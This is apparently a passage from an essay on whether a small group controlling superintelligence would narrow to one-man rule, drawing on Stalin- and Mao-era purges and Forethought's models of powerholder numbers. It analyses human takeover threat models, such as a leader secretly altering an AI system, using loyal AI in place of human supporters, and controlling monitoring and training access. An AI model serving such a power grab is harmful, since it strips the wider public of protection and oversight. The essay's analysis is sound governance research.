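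That condition assumes the group will not narrow, which is the question at issue. Critics reply that rulers who compete with one another will have to put everyone else's welfare last, and that rulers have always preferred advisers who do not question them. If so, they may refuse to build an enforcer that can disobey them. The optimists concede a similar point, that someone whose power is secure is unlikely to bind himself because he would lose freedom. Both points suggest that the members would have to bind themselves before any of them felt secure.

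The optimists also argue that secure power makes people kinder, because it frees them from the competition that tended to make past rulers worse. They blame most of the suffering under dictators on incompetence, ignorance and greed, and expect a ruler with superintelligence to be well informed and have no need to take what others own. This kindness might protect a ruler's former colleagues once the ruler's power was secure. But while several people can still expel one another, each has as much to fear as a member of Stalin's Politburo in the 1920s.

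Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that people willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). Such people would presumably be quicker to turn on their partners. The essay adds that they often do harm because it is useful to them, so they might behave better once they had nothing left to gain.

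Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how the number of powerholders affects the value of the future. In its simplest model, a few people want to use distant space for the best possible purposes, a few rivals want it for something incompatible, and most people care little about it. If B is the number of people in the first group and R the number of rivals, the share of possible value achieved is

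B / (R + B).

If one person in 10,000 belongs to each group, a single ruler chosen at random achieves 0.01 per cent of the possible value on average. Three rulers achieve about 0.03 per cent, seven about 0.07 per cent, and 10,000 about 43 per cent. In this model, preventing a group of seven from narrowing to one matters much less than keeping power from falling to seven people.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. They assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, have equal resources on average and can trade, and that twice the resources are twice as valuable. Forethought estimates an optimum of roughly 10,000 to a million powerholders, but says the result is very sensitive to guesses and thinks the true optimum is probably higher. It also acknowledges that people who seize power together are likely to be unusually similar, so each additional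 person would contribute less than the model implies.

The same work suggests that even a small group might have an advantage over a sole ruler, because its members can argue with one another as equals, while a sole ruler could end up surrounded by people who depend on him and never challenge his views. Most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred, and it disappears if they all think alike or avoid one another.

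### Which historical findings still apply

The early steps of past power struggles seem likely to recur in a small group controlling superintelligence. Leaders usually began with appointments that had an innocent explanation, and moved against their most dangerous colleagues when those colleagues were temporarily weak. With superintelligence, the equivalent steps would be changes to access rights, monitoring and the team that trains the next system. Groups in Iraq, Libya and Mali first removed partners outside their inner circle, so officials or investors who had helped the group controlling superintelligence gain power might be early victims.

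The leader's colleagues would probably still find it hard to act together against him. AI advisers could help them compare information and plan a response, but if the leader controlled those advisers, he would learn who was planning to resist. Stalin, by contrast, had to rely on informers and on police who invented many of the plots they reported.

Superintelligence would remove much of what has protected leaders' allies. Molotov survived partly because Stalin needed someone to run the government, and Zhou partly because Mao needed an administrator. Superintelligence could do both jobs. Amer's officers and OpenAI's employees defeated people with formal authority over them by threatening not to cooperate, but that threat works only when others need the cooperation. For the same reason, the high share of leaders removed by insiders is a poor guide to how secure a leader with superintelligence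 would be, since most of those insiders relied on soldiers or police.

A ruler's death might no longer restore collective rule. Stalin's colleagues began to divide power again as soon as he died, and China's leaders did so within a few years of Mao's death. Forethought points out that advanced medicine might eliminate ageing and that AI does not age. It cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing, presumably because something else usually ends his rule first. Loyal AI might remove many of those other threats, so loyal AI and an end to ageing could together prolong his rule far more than either would alone.

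Killing might become less common even as ruling coalitions narrowed more often. A ruler with superintelligence would have better information and less to fear than the ruler in Gregory and colleagues' model, so he would have less reason to kill harmless people. He could leave his former partners alive and rich but powerless, and a count of purges would not include them.

The historical range for ruling groups, from about a quarter to well over half, can't serve as a forecast because it comes from rulers who needed human supporters and includes groups that outsiders overthrew before they had time to narrow. Loyal AI would raise the rate by removing the need for supporters, while a trustworthy enforcer would lower it. There are no data on the size of either effect.

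The outcome probably depends on how the group shares control of the system. If one person commands it or can secretly alter it, one-man rule is close to certain, whether or not he ever dismisses anyone. If any member can use it against the others, one-man rule is the most likely result and could come quickly. If a majority controls it, the group would probably shrink, but several people could remain in power. The whole group has a reasonable chance of lasting only if the system requires everyone's consent, the members jointly control its training and security, and they set this up before any of them can seize control alone.

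Command by one person is also the easiest arrangement to reach by default. Companies and governments usually have a single head, and Forethought expects such leaders to push for AI that follows their orders. Joint control would require them to accept limits on their authority while they could still refuse.
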